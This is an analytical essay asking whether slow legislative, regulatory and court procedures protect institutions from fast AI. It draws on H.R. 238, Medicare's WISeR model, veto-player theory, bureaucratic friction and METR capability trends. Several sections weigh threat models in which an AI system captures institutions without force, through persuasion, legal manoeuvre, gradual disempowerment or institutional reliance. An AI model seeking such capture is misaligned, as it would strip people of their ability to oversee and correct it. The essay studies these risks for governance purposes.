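# Do slow legislative, judicial and bureaucratic procedures protect institutions from fast AI, or expose them to it?

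## Slow procedures, fast AI and capture without force

Legislatures, courts and government agencies act through set procedures, such as committee stages, votes, public notices, comment periods, hearings and appeals. Procedural delay is the time these procedures take to put a decision into effect or stop an action, which ranges from days to years. Fast AI means AI systems that plan and act, for their own ends or for someone who directs them, much faster than the people and bodies whose job is to check them. Some people think procedural delay protects institutions from fast AI, because anyone who wants lasting control of them has to move slowly, in public and subject to appeal. Others think it exposes them, because a fast actor can leave them with a fait accompli, a change that is completed before anyone with authority over it can respond and is hard to undo.

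Whether slow procedures protect an institution or expose it depends a good deal on whether the actor needs a new decision from the institution or can use one it has already made. Two cases from American health care show the difference.

The U.S. Congress's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), introduced in the House of Representatives on 7 January 2025 as H.R. 238, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs. Even if the bill passed, the state concerned and the Food and Drug Administration would each have to authorize the system. Congress, the state and the FDA are each a veto point, a body or stage whose consent a decision needs before it takes effect. In July 2026, eighteen months after its introduction, the bill was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*.

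The other case began with CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), a notice in the government's official journal. CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, runs Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people. Medicare's contractors generally see a claim only after the treatment, according to the Senate floor record on congress.wiki (2026), though some services need permission first. On 1 July 2025 CMS announced a six-year trial, the WISeR model, that requires advance checks for more services. Private contractors use AI to review the requests, but a licensed clinician has to decide any denial, according to Particle.news' *Medicare to Test AI-Screened Prior Authorization in Six States Starting in 2026*. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives 25 July 2025 as the deadline for companies to apply, 6 November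 as the date CMS named the participants, and 1 January 2026 as the date the model started in six states.

Congress did not vote on any of this. As Norton Rose Fulbright's *CMMI ushers in new era with WISeR model* points out, CMS relied on section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which Congress had added years earlier through the Affordable Care Act. This is standing authority, meaning power that an official, agency or company has already been granted and can use without a new decision.

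Through WISeR, CMS took half a year to bring AI into decisions about patients' care under authority it already had, while H.R. 238, which needed a new statute, had not got past its first committee in three times as long. The two are not the same process at different speeds, since most bills die in committee whatever their merits. WISeR is also not an example of capture, because officials chose it, published it six months ahead and kept a human clinician in charge of denials.

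### How a bill, a rule and a lawsuit proceed

The details below describe the US federal government. A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to a committee. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text and send it to the full chamber, or it may do nothing. If one chamber passes the bill, the other has to pass the same text, and in the Senate a minority can usually hold up the vote until 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes it, and two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of its two-year Congress, which for H.R. 238 is 3 January 2027.

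Agencies make rules under statutes that Congress has already passed. Usually, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from the public, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons and its answers to serious objections. A White House office reviews the more significant rules, usually before both the proposed and final versions are published. People whom the rule harms can then sue. An agency may skip notice and comment if it has good cause, and many agency actions are not rules of this kind. CMS published a notice with a start date for WISeR instead of a proposed rule.

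A lawsuit starts with a complaint in a district court. A plaintiff who cannot wait for the case to be decided can ask for an early injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The quickest kind is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant without hearing the other side. A preliminary injunction normally follows a hearing and can last until judgment. The losing side can appeal against it immediately and ask for a stay, which suspends the lower court's ruling during the appeal. After the final judgment, the losing side can appeal again and then petition the Supreme Court, which turns down most petitions.

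The first seven rows of the table list periods set by the Constitution, federal statutes, the rules of court and Executive Order 12866, which has governed White House review since 1993. The last two rows give the time that passed in the health-care cases.

| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| President signs or vetoes a bill | 10 days, not counting Sundays |
| Public comments on a proposed rule | 60 days in most cases |
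| White House review of a significant rule | up to 90 days, with extensions |
| Wait between publishing a final rule and its taking effect | at least 30 days; 60 for a major rule |
| Temporary restraining order without notice to the other side | lasts up to 14 days, renewable |
| Deadline for appealing a civil judgment | 30 days; 60 if the federal government is a party |
| Deadline for a petition to the Supreme Court | 90 days |
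| H.R. 238, introduction to July 2026 | 18 months, still in committee |
| WISeR, notice to launch | 6 months |

Most of the delay lies outside these limits. No deadline forces a committee to act on a bill. An agency can take as long as it likes to draft a proposal, and reading and answering the comments commonly takes longer than collecting them. Judges also mostly rule when they are ready. An ordinary rule needs about three months after it is proposed to take effect, even if staff answer the comments overnight, and a year or more is common.

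The three procedures also apply at different times. Bills and rules often work as prior approval, where an action may not begin until an authority has consented. Lawsuits are mostly later review, where opponents challenge an action that was free to begin at once. Delay in a legislature therefore holds back the person who wants a new power, while delay in a court holds back the person who objects, unless the court grants an injunction.

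### Who might capture an institution, and what would count

Capture without force means gaining lasting control of an institution's decisions through persuasion, money, legal manoeuvre or reliance. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, gives a self-interested reason why an AI system, or anyone with one, might prefer this to violence. People would retaliate against force, perhaps by trying to shut the system down, and they would have other AI systems to help them. Trade and other peaceful dealings might get an AI what it wants at less risk. Bales grants that economic pressure and social manipulation could still give it power over people. But he adds that it is then harder to argue that AI would disempower people, because the argument must explain why dealings they enter peacefully should end with their losing control. Any account of capture without force needs to explain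 this too.

Legal manoeuvre is the least familiar item in the definition. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use the law by buying data under contract, negotiating licences and going to court when a supplier cheats them. Agents can already draft legislation and interpret contracts. But they are not legal persons, and Kolt acknowledges considerable obstacles to their suing anyone. For now, an agent can use a court only through a human or a company.

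The captor could be an AI pursuing its own ends. Bales uses "takeover" for cases in which AI systems themselves actively seize power. Such an AI would need goals of its own, a reason to seek power for them, and people who lend it their legal standing, knowingly or not. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, but he thinks the possibility is worth studying.

A person or faction using AI already has that standing. A company can sue and lobby in its own name, and an official can sign orders. AI adds labour, so the same people can produce more drafts, filings and messages, and produce them sooner. Bales distinguishes this possibility from takeover because a group of humans ends up with the power, at the expense of all other humans. Courts can fine or jail such people and voters can vote them out, but they can't do the same to software.

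An institution can also lose control by coming to rely on AI, without anyone plotting to take it. Bales mentions a world in which AI systems work in so many places that people struggle to understand and shape events. In a single agency, this might mean a benefits office that has let its caseworkers go and can no longer decide claims without a vendor's system. Control may pass to the vendor, or to no one in particular. A procedure that works by making attempts to take control public offers less protection here, because there is no attempt to expose.

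How much control must people lose, and for how long, before the loss amounts to capture? Bales distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, where power means the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build a decent life. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Power over others is not always domination. A basketball coach tells the players what to do, but does not disempower them, because they consent and the instructions are for their good.

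Bales writes about the disenfranchisement of humanity as a whole, but the concept also applies well to a single institution. An institution has suffered a lasting loss of control when the people with legal authority over it can no longer overrule, replace or switch off whatever steers its decisions, by any procedure that is still open to them and whose consequences they could bear. Losing a vote or signing one bad contract does not meet this standard. WISeR falls far short of it, because Congress can legislate against the model, which ends in 2031 in any case. The benefits office without caseworkers comes closer, even if every statute that governs it is unchanged.

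Persuasion makes the line harder to draw. If an AI system shaped what legislators and voters want, they would keep every formal power but use it as the system had steered them to. Bales does not class this as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues. The standard above is also hard to apply here, because people who have come to agree with the system will not try to overrule it.

### How fast AI is in late 2026

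METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what AI agents can do unaided. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also finds that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows roughly threefold in the six months WISeR took to start, and about 32-fold in the eighteen months that H.R. 238 had spent in Congress by July.

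A horizon of 27 hours describes how hard the task is, not how long the model works, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A job that would take a software engineer more than three working days may therefore take an agent a day or less. The growth rate is also more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty about human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

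None of this measures political skill. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and designs them to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. The humans who set the times start each task with little or no background on it, as a new hire would. Getting a bill through a committee, by contrast, depends on other people and on knowing what they want and remember, and the result may not be clear for months. METR notes that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is scored holistically rather than automatically.

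Models did worse on the November tests that called for judgment. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Results were improving even on this kind of work. On evaluation design, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

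Data from inside the AI companies point to a wider gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. For the best models of 1 September, the extrapolation gave tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about twelve minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine. Naam disputes the extrapolation, not METR's measured results, and 80% is a stricter standard than 50%. Still, the gap between tidy and untidy technical work is large. These figures don't measure how much further behind AI might be at the work of a lobbyist or a party whip. They do make it safe to assume that an AI can do the drafting and coding in a campaign, where the result can be checked, far faster than an agency can hold a comment period.

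### Three claims about procedure

The view that slow procedures protect institutions depends on three claims, each of which could hold for some actors or routes but not others.

One argument that slow procedures protect institutions is that they delay capture. An actor that needs a new statute, rule or judgment must wait for it, however quickly the actor can draft the papers. The argument is weaker where the actor can use authority that already exists. How much protection the delay gives also depends on how the time the actor needs compares with the response time, which is the time needed to notice an action, decide to stop it and enforce that decision.

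Another is that procedure makes capture visible. Bills, proposed rules and court filings are mostly public, so opponents can read them and object. This protects people only if someone recognises what the documents mean together while there is still time to act, and an institution may grow more reliant on a vendor without any single document looking alarming.

The last is that procedure makes capture reversible, since a later legislature can repeal a law and a court can strike down a rule or order an agency to stop. This holds only while legislators and judges remain independent and the institution can still work without whatever they remove.

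## The case that slow procedures protect institutions

People who defend slow procedure mostly defend slow lawmaking. Their best-known arguments come from the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the proposed US Constitution. Madison, in *The Federalist 62* (1788), defended the Senate, a second chamber that would have to agree to every law. (Hamilton claimed the essay too, but historians generally credit Madison.)

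Madison's first concern was that people in government may forget whom they serve and betray the public. A second chamber makes this harder because a plotter has to corrupt two bodies instead of one. Madison added that this works better the less alike the two bodies are. As a hypothetical example, if each chamber would approve a corrupt scheme one time in ten, and they judge independently, both will approve it one time in a hundred. If the second chamber simply copies the first, the scheme is delayed but still passes one time in ten.

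Madison also thought that a large single assembly gives way easily to sudden passions and to the leaders of factions. He worried about laws that change too often, because every new rule on trade or taxes profits the few who watch for it and can trace its consequences, at the expense of everyone else. In 1788 those few were people with the money and time to follow the legislature. Anyone whose AI can read every new rule on the day it comes out has the same advantage on a larger scale. By Madison's reasoning, then, a legislature that sped up to match AI would mostly help the people who own the best AI.

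Madison conceded that such a complicated check would sometimes do harm, but he accepted this because he thought the American governments of his day made too many laws too easily. Few people would say that of Congress now. The Congressional Research Service's *Separating Power* (2014) notes that many blamed gridlock for what might become the least productive Congress ever.

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Hamilton wrote that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". He argued that disputes between parties hold up some good plans, but also make people deliberate and restrain the majority. For the executive, he wanted a single president who could act decisively, secretly and fast, because he thought the country needed this to enforce its laws and to defend liberty against ambition and faction. He also thought one person was easier to watch than a council, whose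 members can blame each other when something goes wrong. His argument therefore supports slow lawmaking, but not slow enforcement, such as an agency taking two years to stop an unlawful AI system.

Later judges thought delay was worth accepting. Louis Brandeis wrote in a 1926 dissent, which the Supreme Court has often cited since, that the Constitution divides power to save people from autocracy through friction between the branches. In 1952 Felix Frankfurter granted that a government cannot always act swiftly if people can challenge it in court, but he thought the safeguards justified this limit.

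### Why each extra consent makes change rarer

In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis turned Madison's intuition into a model. He called the people and bodies at the veto points "veto players". In the United States they are normally the House, the Senate and the president.

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) makes the argument geometrically. Each veto player has a favourite policy and accepts only proposals that are closer to it than the current policy is. A proposal can pass only if every veto player accepts it, and Tsebelis calls the set of proposals that can pass the winset of the status quo. Adding a veto player either shrinks the winset or leaves it unchanged, because one more player must accept each proposal.

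A made-up example shows both possibilities. Suppose AI systems now decide 20% of the claims at a benefits agency with no human involved. The House would like 80%, so it would accept any increase. The Senate would like 50%, so it would accept any share between 20% and 80%, because all of these are closer to 50% than the current share is. If only the two chambers had a say, any share in that range could pass. Requiring the president's consent changes the result as follows.

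| Share the president would like | Shares that could pass |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 20% to 80%, as before |
| 30% | 20% to 40% |
| 10% | none, so the share stays at 20% |

In the first row, the president's veto makes no difference because the president's view lies between those of the two chambers. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule, and in *Veto Players* (2002) he warns that it can make a simple count of the bodies that must consent misleading. He quotes Madison's remark about dissimilar chambers as an early version of the same idea.

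Tsebelis tested the prediction on laws about working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies. Countries with one or few veto players passed significant laws more often than countries with many, especially when the many players were ideologically far apart. The European Union's history also fits the prediction. Until 1987 its member governments mostly decided by unanimity, which made each of them a veto player. The Single European Act let them decide many questions by qualified majority, and within five years they had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. The new voting rule was probably not the only cause, since governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably wanted the single market already.

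Tsebelis is neutral on whether stability is good, and observes that people who like the status quo will like institutions that preserve it. His model supports a defence of slow procedures only if we also assume that the institutions are worth preserving as they are, or at least that whatever a captor would replace them with is worse. That assumption seems easy to grant while humans still control the institutions, but it becomes harder once the status quo includes a good deal of AI.

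### Where opponents could stop a bill

Suppose members of the House introduce a bill to give an AI system the final decision on claims for Social Security disability insurance. The system's developer is running the campaign for the bill, and has used its models to write the legislation, the briefings and a personal letter to every member of Congress in one afternoon.

The bill goes first to the House Ways and Means Committee, which handles Social Security. The committee's chair can stop it by never scheduling it. If the committee approves it, the text and the committee's report are public, so disability groups, agency staff and rival AI companies can read them and ask the full House to vote the bill down or add a right to a human hearing. If they lose there, they can try again in the Senate, using what they have learned about the bill and its backers. Senators represent whole states, and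 about two thirds of them do not face the next election, so the arguments and favours that worked in the House may not work on them. On the Senate floor, 41 senators can usually block the bill. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but Congress's rules generally keep changes to Social Security out of them.

The president can then veto the bill. If the president signs it, the Social Security Administration has to put it into practice, normally by making rules on which opponents can comment. Congress also funds the agency's running costs, usually year by year, and either chamber can refuse money for the system. A claimant who loses her benefits can sue, arguing that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitles her to a decision by a person. A judge could suspend the system while considering her case.

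The bill's supporters have to win at nearly every stage, so a single win may be enough for its opponents. The developer's AI can produce the papers for every stage at once, but it cannot make a committee chair call a hearing. Delay helps the opponents because each stage gives them notice of the next and weeks or months to find allies.

Congress went through a shorter version of this in 2025, when it considered a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban was the top priority of major technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The House passed it as part of the president's budget bill. A handful of Republican senators then objected that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states'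 rights, as The Markup's *State AI Regulations Safe After Senate Strips Moratorium From Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) reports. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* describes several weeks of negotiation, which ended on 1 July during a 27-hour voting session. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, that removed the ban, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

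So a second chamber stopped a measure that had money, access and a House majority behind it, even though opponents could not filibuster the budget bill that contained it. The rest of the bill passed the Senate by a single vote and became law three days later. This is good evidence that veto points can work against powerful technology companies, but weaker evidence that they can prevent capture by fast AI. The ban was easy to understand, and it threatened state officials, who had their own reasons to fight it. A change that was harder to follow, or that cost no one with influence in Washington anything, would meet less resistance.

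### Friction inside the agencies

Laws and orders have little effect until officials carry them out, and some recent defenders of slowness focus on that stage. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), an essay for The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracies "operate on friction". Officials argue with each other, talk back to their superiors and drag their feet over decisions they oppose. People who study organisations usually treat this as a defect, since an agent should do what the principal wants. Livermore thinks that in a liberal democracy even an elected government should meet resistance from the people who work for it, because this slows hasty or tyrannical uses of power.

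Livermore therefore separates two ways of using AI in government. In an algocracy, algorithms support public administration, but people still run the institutions and can disagree and refuse. In an algoarchy, those opportunities to resist are gone, and authority runs directly from the top to the citizen. Other writers use "algocracy" for any rule by algorithm, so Livermore's sense is narrower than usual.

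He thinks a human in the loop is not enough to avoid an algoarchy. If the disability agency kept a thousand employees in separate cubicles, each clicking "approve" on whatever the AI proposed, people would control the decisions only formally. For real control, they would need colleagues to argue with and a realistic chance of getting a decision changed. This test is stricter than WISeR's rule about clinicians and denials, which does not show how freely the clinicians can disagree with the software or with the contractor that employs them.

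Livermore accepts that AI might make some decisions now left to officials. Albania has announced that an AI system will choose the winners of all its public contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, to stop corruption. He thinks this may be defensible, because procurement looks like a technical matter and corruption there is a recognised problem. But he points out that contracts can also help new communities gain a foothold in politics, and that a governing coalition might lock in criteria that prevent this. He offers no general test for which functions need human friction. This is a serious gap, because officials can use the same discretion to resist bad orders or to take bribes.

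Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, make a similar argument about the number of officials and how long they serve. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, wrote about the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group in the second Trump administration. They describe the civil service as "ballast that resists institutional change". A president can sign an order in a minute, but it may have no real effect until many public servants change what they do, and career officials usually outlast presidents. Replacing tens of thousands of them is a huge undertaking. If AI did their work, a president could redirect a welfare programme to favour one group by changing a single prompt.

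On this account, much of the delay that protects people comes from agency staff. An agency that automated its work would lose much of that protection even if Congress left every statute and comment period in place. Schneier and Sanders mainly fear an authoritarian leader, who would find an obedient AI useful. If the AI had goals of its own, the loss of staff would still be dangerous, because fewer people could see what it was doing and refuse to go along.

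Huq and Ginsburg (2018), in *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, think that millions of federal employees who are hard to dismiss form a formidable barrier to quick changes. Drawing on the legal scholar Jennifer Nou, they say officials can slow a programme down, build a written record that favours one outcome, leak to the press, call in an inspector general or, in the extreme, go to court. When officials under George W. Bush hired career staff based on their politics, the Justice Department's inspector general exposed it, though prosecutors declined to bring charges.

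But this protection rests on statutes and custom, not the Constitution's text, and by 2026 it had weakened. In *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, Aziz Huq told Gultasli that the Trump administration had been quite successful in attacking or ignoring the statutes that insulate the civil service. He added that the Supreme Court had just accepted, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that a president may remove almost any official in the executive branch. If he is right, a president can now remove some of the officials who provide this protection without using any AI.

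Defenders of friction don't defend all of it. In *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, a 2026 companion piece to a conversation with Schneier, Gao says that friction "is not uniformly desirable in democracy". He gives the example of people who can't read the language of government and so struggle to take part in debates or get services. Machine translation helps them, as it does in the European Union with its 24 official languages, but the same tools also help governments extend their reach. A sensible version of the protective view would therefore keep delays that people in power face, such as a second vote or a hearing, and drop those that keep ordinary people from being heard. Some delays affect both groups. A long comment period, for example, slows the agency but also makes anyone who needs the rule wait.

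### Capture that is lawful and gradual

The discussion so far has covered captors who want something that opponents could recognise and vote down. The main objection to the view that slow procedures protect institutions is that capture may happen lawfully, in small steps that pass every stage, and that slow procedures then make it hard to undo.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen with AI even if nobody planned it. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them as taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks. As AI takes over this work, states need people less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less to lose by ignoring its voters, much like a government funded by oil. An automated security force has fewer members who might refuse an order. AI may also draft and interpret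 laws until people can't follow them without its help. Each agency adopts AI because it is cheaper or better, and each country because its rivals do, while elections continue but have less and less effect on what governments do.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that checks and balances would prevent this. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to lobby for rules that let them replace more. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, those people come to depend on the state and have less leverage over it. Kulveit and colleagues propose faster democratic processes as one remedy, which is nearly the opposite of what defenders of delay recommend. They argue from mechanisms and historical parallels. They do not measure how far the process has gone, but they call for metrics for doing so.

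The human precedents are better documented. Huq and Ginsburg distinguish a rapid collapse of democracy, such as a coup, from constitutional retrogression, a slow decay of competitive elections, free speech and association, and the rule of law. Retrogression happens through many small changes that may each look harmless or even justified. They find that over the previous quarter-century the risk of sudden collapse had fallen around the world while the risk of retrogression had risen sharply. Hungary's government followed proper parliamentary procedure in passing all the laws that consolidated its power, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Can Democracy Survive*. Ginsburg and Huq counted significant backsliding in 25 countries since the Second World War. In the 2026 interview, Huq said that democratic erosion in the United States was also proceeding "under the cover of law",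 citing the redrawing of electoral districts as an example.

Tsebelis's own findings help explain why veto points let this kind of change through. In his data, countries with many veto players passed few significant laws but many insignificant ones. He makes a similar point about American health care in the 1990s, when President Clinton's ambitious plan failed and smaller changes later passed. A system with many veto points blocks big steps better than small ones, so a patient captor can get through it by taking small steps.

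Party loyalty also makes veto points less different from each other than they look on paper. Madison relied on the two chambers being different. Huq and Ginsburg argue that members of Congress now care more about their party than about the powers of their branch, and that a Congress controlled by the president's party is therefore as likely to help the president as to restrain him. A minority in Congress also can't normally compel testimony or sue on the institution's behalf. In Tsebelis's terms, if one disciplined party held the House, the Senate and the presidency, the three would count as a single veto player.

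A gradual captor, however, gives up the advantage of speed. If capturing an agency through small lawful steps takes ten years, voters can object in five congressional elections, and a two-year court case is quick enough to matter. Hungary is also a poor example of many veto points failing, because its parliament has a single chamber and from 2010 the governing party held the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite the constitution alone. The lesson may be that a country needs more veto points, held by more groups.

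The United States does have more of them, and Huq and Ginsburg themselves supply some evidence that they help. The Constitution is so hard to amend that would-be autocrats lose one of their most useful tools. Statutes passed under earlier presidents bind later ones until Congress repeals them. Huq told Gultasli that because state and local officials run elections, it is extraordinarily costly for the federal government to take them over. He thinks this is why President Trump has been asking Congress for the SAVE Act, which would partly federalise election administration. A president who needs a power from Congress has to ask for it in public, and Congress may refuse.

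The reply works fairly well against people who need to change the law. It works less well the more they can weaken elections along the way, since the ten years then contain fewer real chances to object. Huq says that redistricting has left very few competitive seats in the House. This fits the view he and Ginsburg share that American resistance to erosion depends more on politics than on the design of institutions. Take Care's *Multidimensional Separation(s) of Powers and Questions of Democratic Erosion* discusses a passage in which they call that resistance "contingent". Procedure gives opponents time, but this only helps if there are opponents who want to use it and are strong enough to win.

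The reply mostly fails against growing reliance on AI. An agency may need no new law to hand over its work, so there may be no bill to stop. Once it has handed the work over, the veto points protect the new arrangement. Suppose that in the benefits example an earlier administration has used its standing authority to raise the share of claims that AI decides from 20% to 60%, and the agency has let its caseworkers go. The Senate would still like 50% and the president 30%, so both want to lower the share. But the agency would need money from Congress to hire and train people, and the House, which would like 80%, can refuse. The veto that would have let any one of the three block a law raising the share now lets any one of them block a law lowering it.

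Tsebelis makes the same point more generally, arguing that institutions that promote stability make even a bad status quo hard to change. He also expects officials and judges to act more independently where laws are hard to pass, because legislators can't easily overrule them. So the veto points that would stop H.R. 238 also make it harder for Congress to stop an agency from adopting AI under its existing powers.

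## The case that slow procedures leave institutions exposed

People who think slow procedures leave institutions exposed can accept everything Tsebelis says about new laws. They worry that when institutions have to respond to something that has already happened, the problem may spread while legislators get the approvals they need to stop it.

The political scientist William Scheuerman set out a general version of this worry in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004). He noticed that classical liberal writers associated each branch of government with a different period of time. Legislatures look to the future because they write general rules for cases that have not come up yet, courts look to the past because they judge what someone has already done, and the executive deals with the present. This division works as long as conditions change slowly enough that rules still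 fit after a long debate. When technology and the economy change faster, statutes go out of date sooner, legislators hand more discretion to officials, and power moves to the executive, which can act at once. Scheuerman regretted this shift and looked for ways to help legislatures keep up.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule gave a similar diagnosis in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) but were much less troubled by it. They argued that legislatures and courts come too late in a crisis. The executive acts first, relying on old statutes or on powers it claims under the Constitution. Congress then passes a law that gives the executive most of what it wants, and judges mostly defer until the danger has passed. Their main examples were the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. They thought that politics restrains presidents better than Madison's separation of powers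 does, because presidents need votes and public trust.

If Posner and Vermeule are right, legislatures and courts were already too slow for crises that lasted weeks. Fast AI could also outpace political restraints on the president, a problem they did not have to consider. Voters can punish a president only after they find out what happened, and by then it may be hard to undo.

Slow procedures can be late in two ways. A rule may come into force after the technology it governs has changed, usually over months or years. Or someone may finish an action before a court or legislature can review it, perhaps within minutes. Writing rules faster would help with outdated rules, but even a legislature that could pass a law in a week would be too slow to interrupt a three-minute cyberattack.

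### Rules that lag behind the technology

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, points out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A rule can therefore fail to cover the systems it was meant to cover, even if lawmakers understood the technology when they began. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers. A model below the threshold may now be able to do things that only models above it could do when lawmakers set it.

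Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence leave people open to harm. Secrecy makes the wait longer, because AI companies know things about their models that officials do not, and they use more capable models internally than the ones they sell.

The European Union has struggled both to write AI rules that keep up with the technology and to apply them on schedule. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before the Act became law in August 2024. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them to as late as December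 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. On that timetable, the duties would take effect more than six years after the Commission proposed them.

American agencies have a related problem that lawyers call ossification. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes how required analyses, White House reviews and the threat of lawsuits have piled up until even a modest rule takes an agency a lot of time and legal work. Agency lawyers draft with an imagined lawsuit in mind and can veto whatever they think a judge would reject. Some agencies avoid making rules altogether and instead issue guidance or bring individual enforcement cases, which is quicker but gives the public less say. This complicates the argument that slow procedures make decisions visible, because officials have a reason to go around a public procedure if it becomes slow enough.

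The federal courts have had similar trouble with their own rules. The committee of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the rules of evidence has studied AI since about 2023. It worries, among other things, that someone might present an AI's conclusion, such as a facial recognition match, through a witness who ran the system but cannot explain how it works. The reliability test for expert witnesses does not clearly cover this. In August 2025 the committee published a draft Rule 707, which would apply that test to the AI's output.

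Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a few commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said it was already occurring in criminal cases. They also disagreed about whether a court should ever admit such evidence without an expert. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft and put it off for further study, along with the problem of deepfakes. It was also reviewing a survey of nearly 1,000 judges, according to Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*. By then the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), so the process would take at least six years from the start of the study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As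 Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

This delay probably does less harm than its length suggests, because judges can already exclude evidence that is likely to mislead a jury. The wait also seems to have improved the draft. The first version covered anything "machine-generated", which most commenters thought too broad, and the new one covers only AI. Bloomberg Law suggests that waiting longer may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

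### Courts that answer too late

Dickinson does not think lawmakers should try to catch up with AI. He would rather let courts apply broad old principles to new facts, because he thinks courts usually adapt sooner than legislatures and agencies do. In his view, fraud is still fraud whatever tool someone uses, and laws written for one technology tend to become outdated and to favour the large companies that help shape them.

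Wilf-Townsend (2026), a law professor at Georgetown, thinks courts are too slow to rein in unregulated AI. His paper, *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, cites a count of 105 copyright lawsuits against AI companies. The best known is the New York Times's 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles to train AI models. In the first months of 2026, the docket, which lists every filing and order, went from entry 1,082, about access to some of Microsoft's records, to entry 1,266, about the questioning of an expert. By May it had more than 1,300 entries, and the trial court still seemed far from a decision. By comparison, Anthropic's annualised revenue roughly doubled in the first three months of that year, from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

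Wilf-Townsend argues that this growth changes how judges will decide. The amount that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in AI in 2026 would rank 25th among national economies by output. The law on training with copyrighted text is unclear enough that a judge could plausibly rule either way, but few would endanger an industry of that size. Companies could have planned their businesses around an early ruling, but a ruling against them now might force them to dismantle what they have built. By May 2026, only one copyright ruling had led to major liability for an AI company. That case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, settled for $1.5 billion. The judge based liability on pirated copies and avoided holding that training itself breaks copyright law.

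This is a fait accompli that developed in full view of the courts. It is also a mild form of capture through reliance, since judges keep their full authority but find one of the possible rulings too disruptive to make. Wilf-Townsend hopes the courts will allow training, so he doesn't object to the likely result, but his claim about judges is still a forecast. The cases also show an industry growing faster than the lawsuits against it can proceed, which is different from an AI system acting before a court can stop it.

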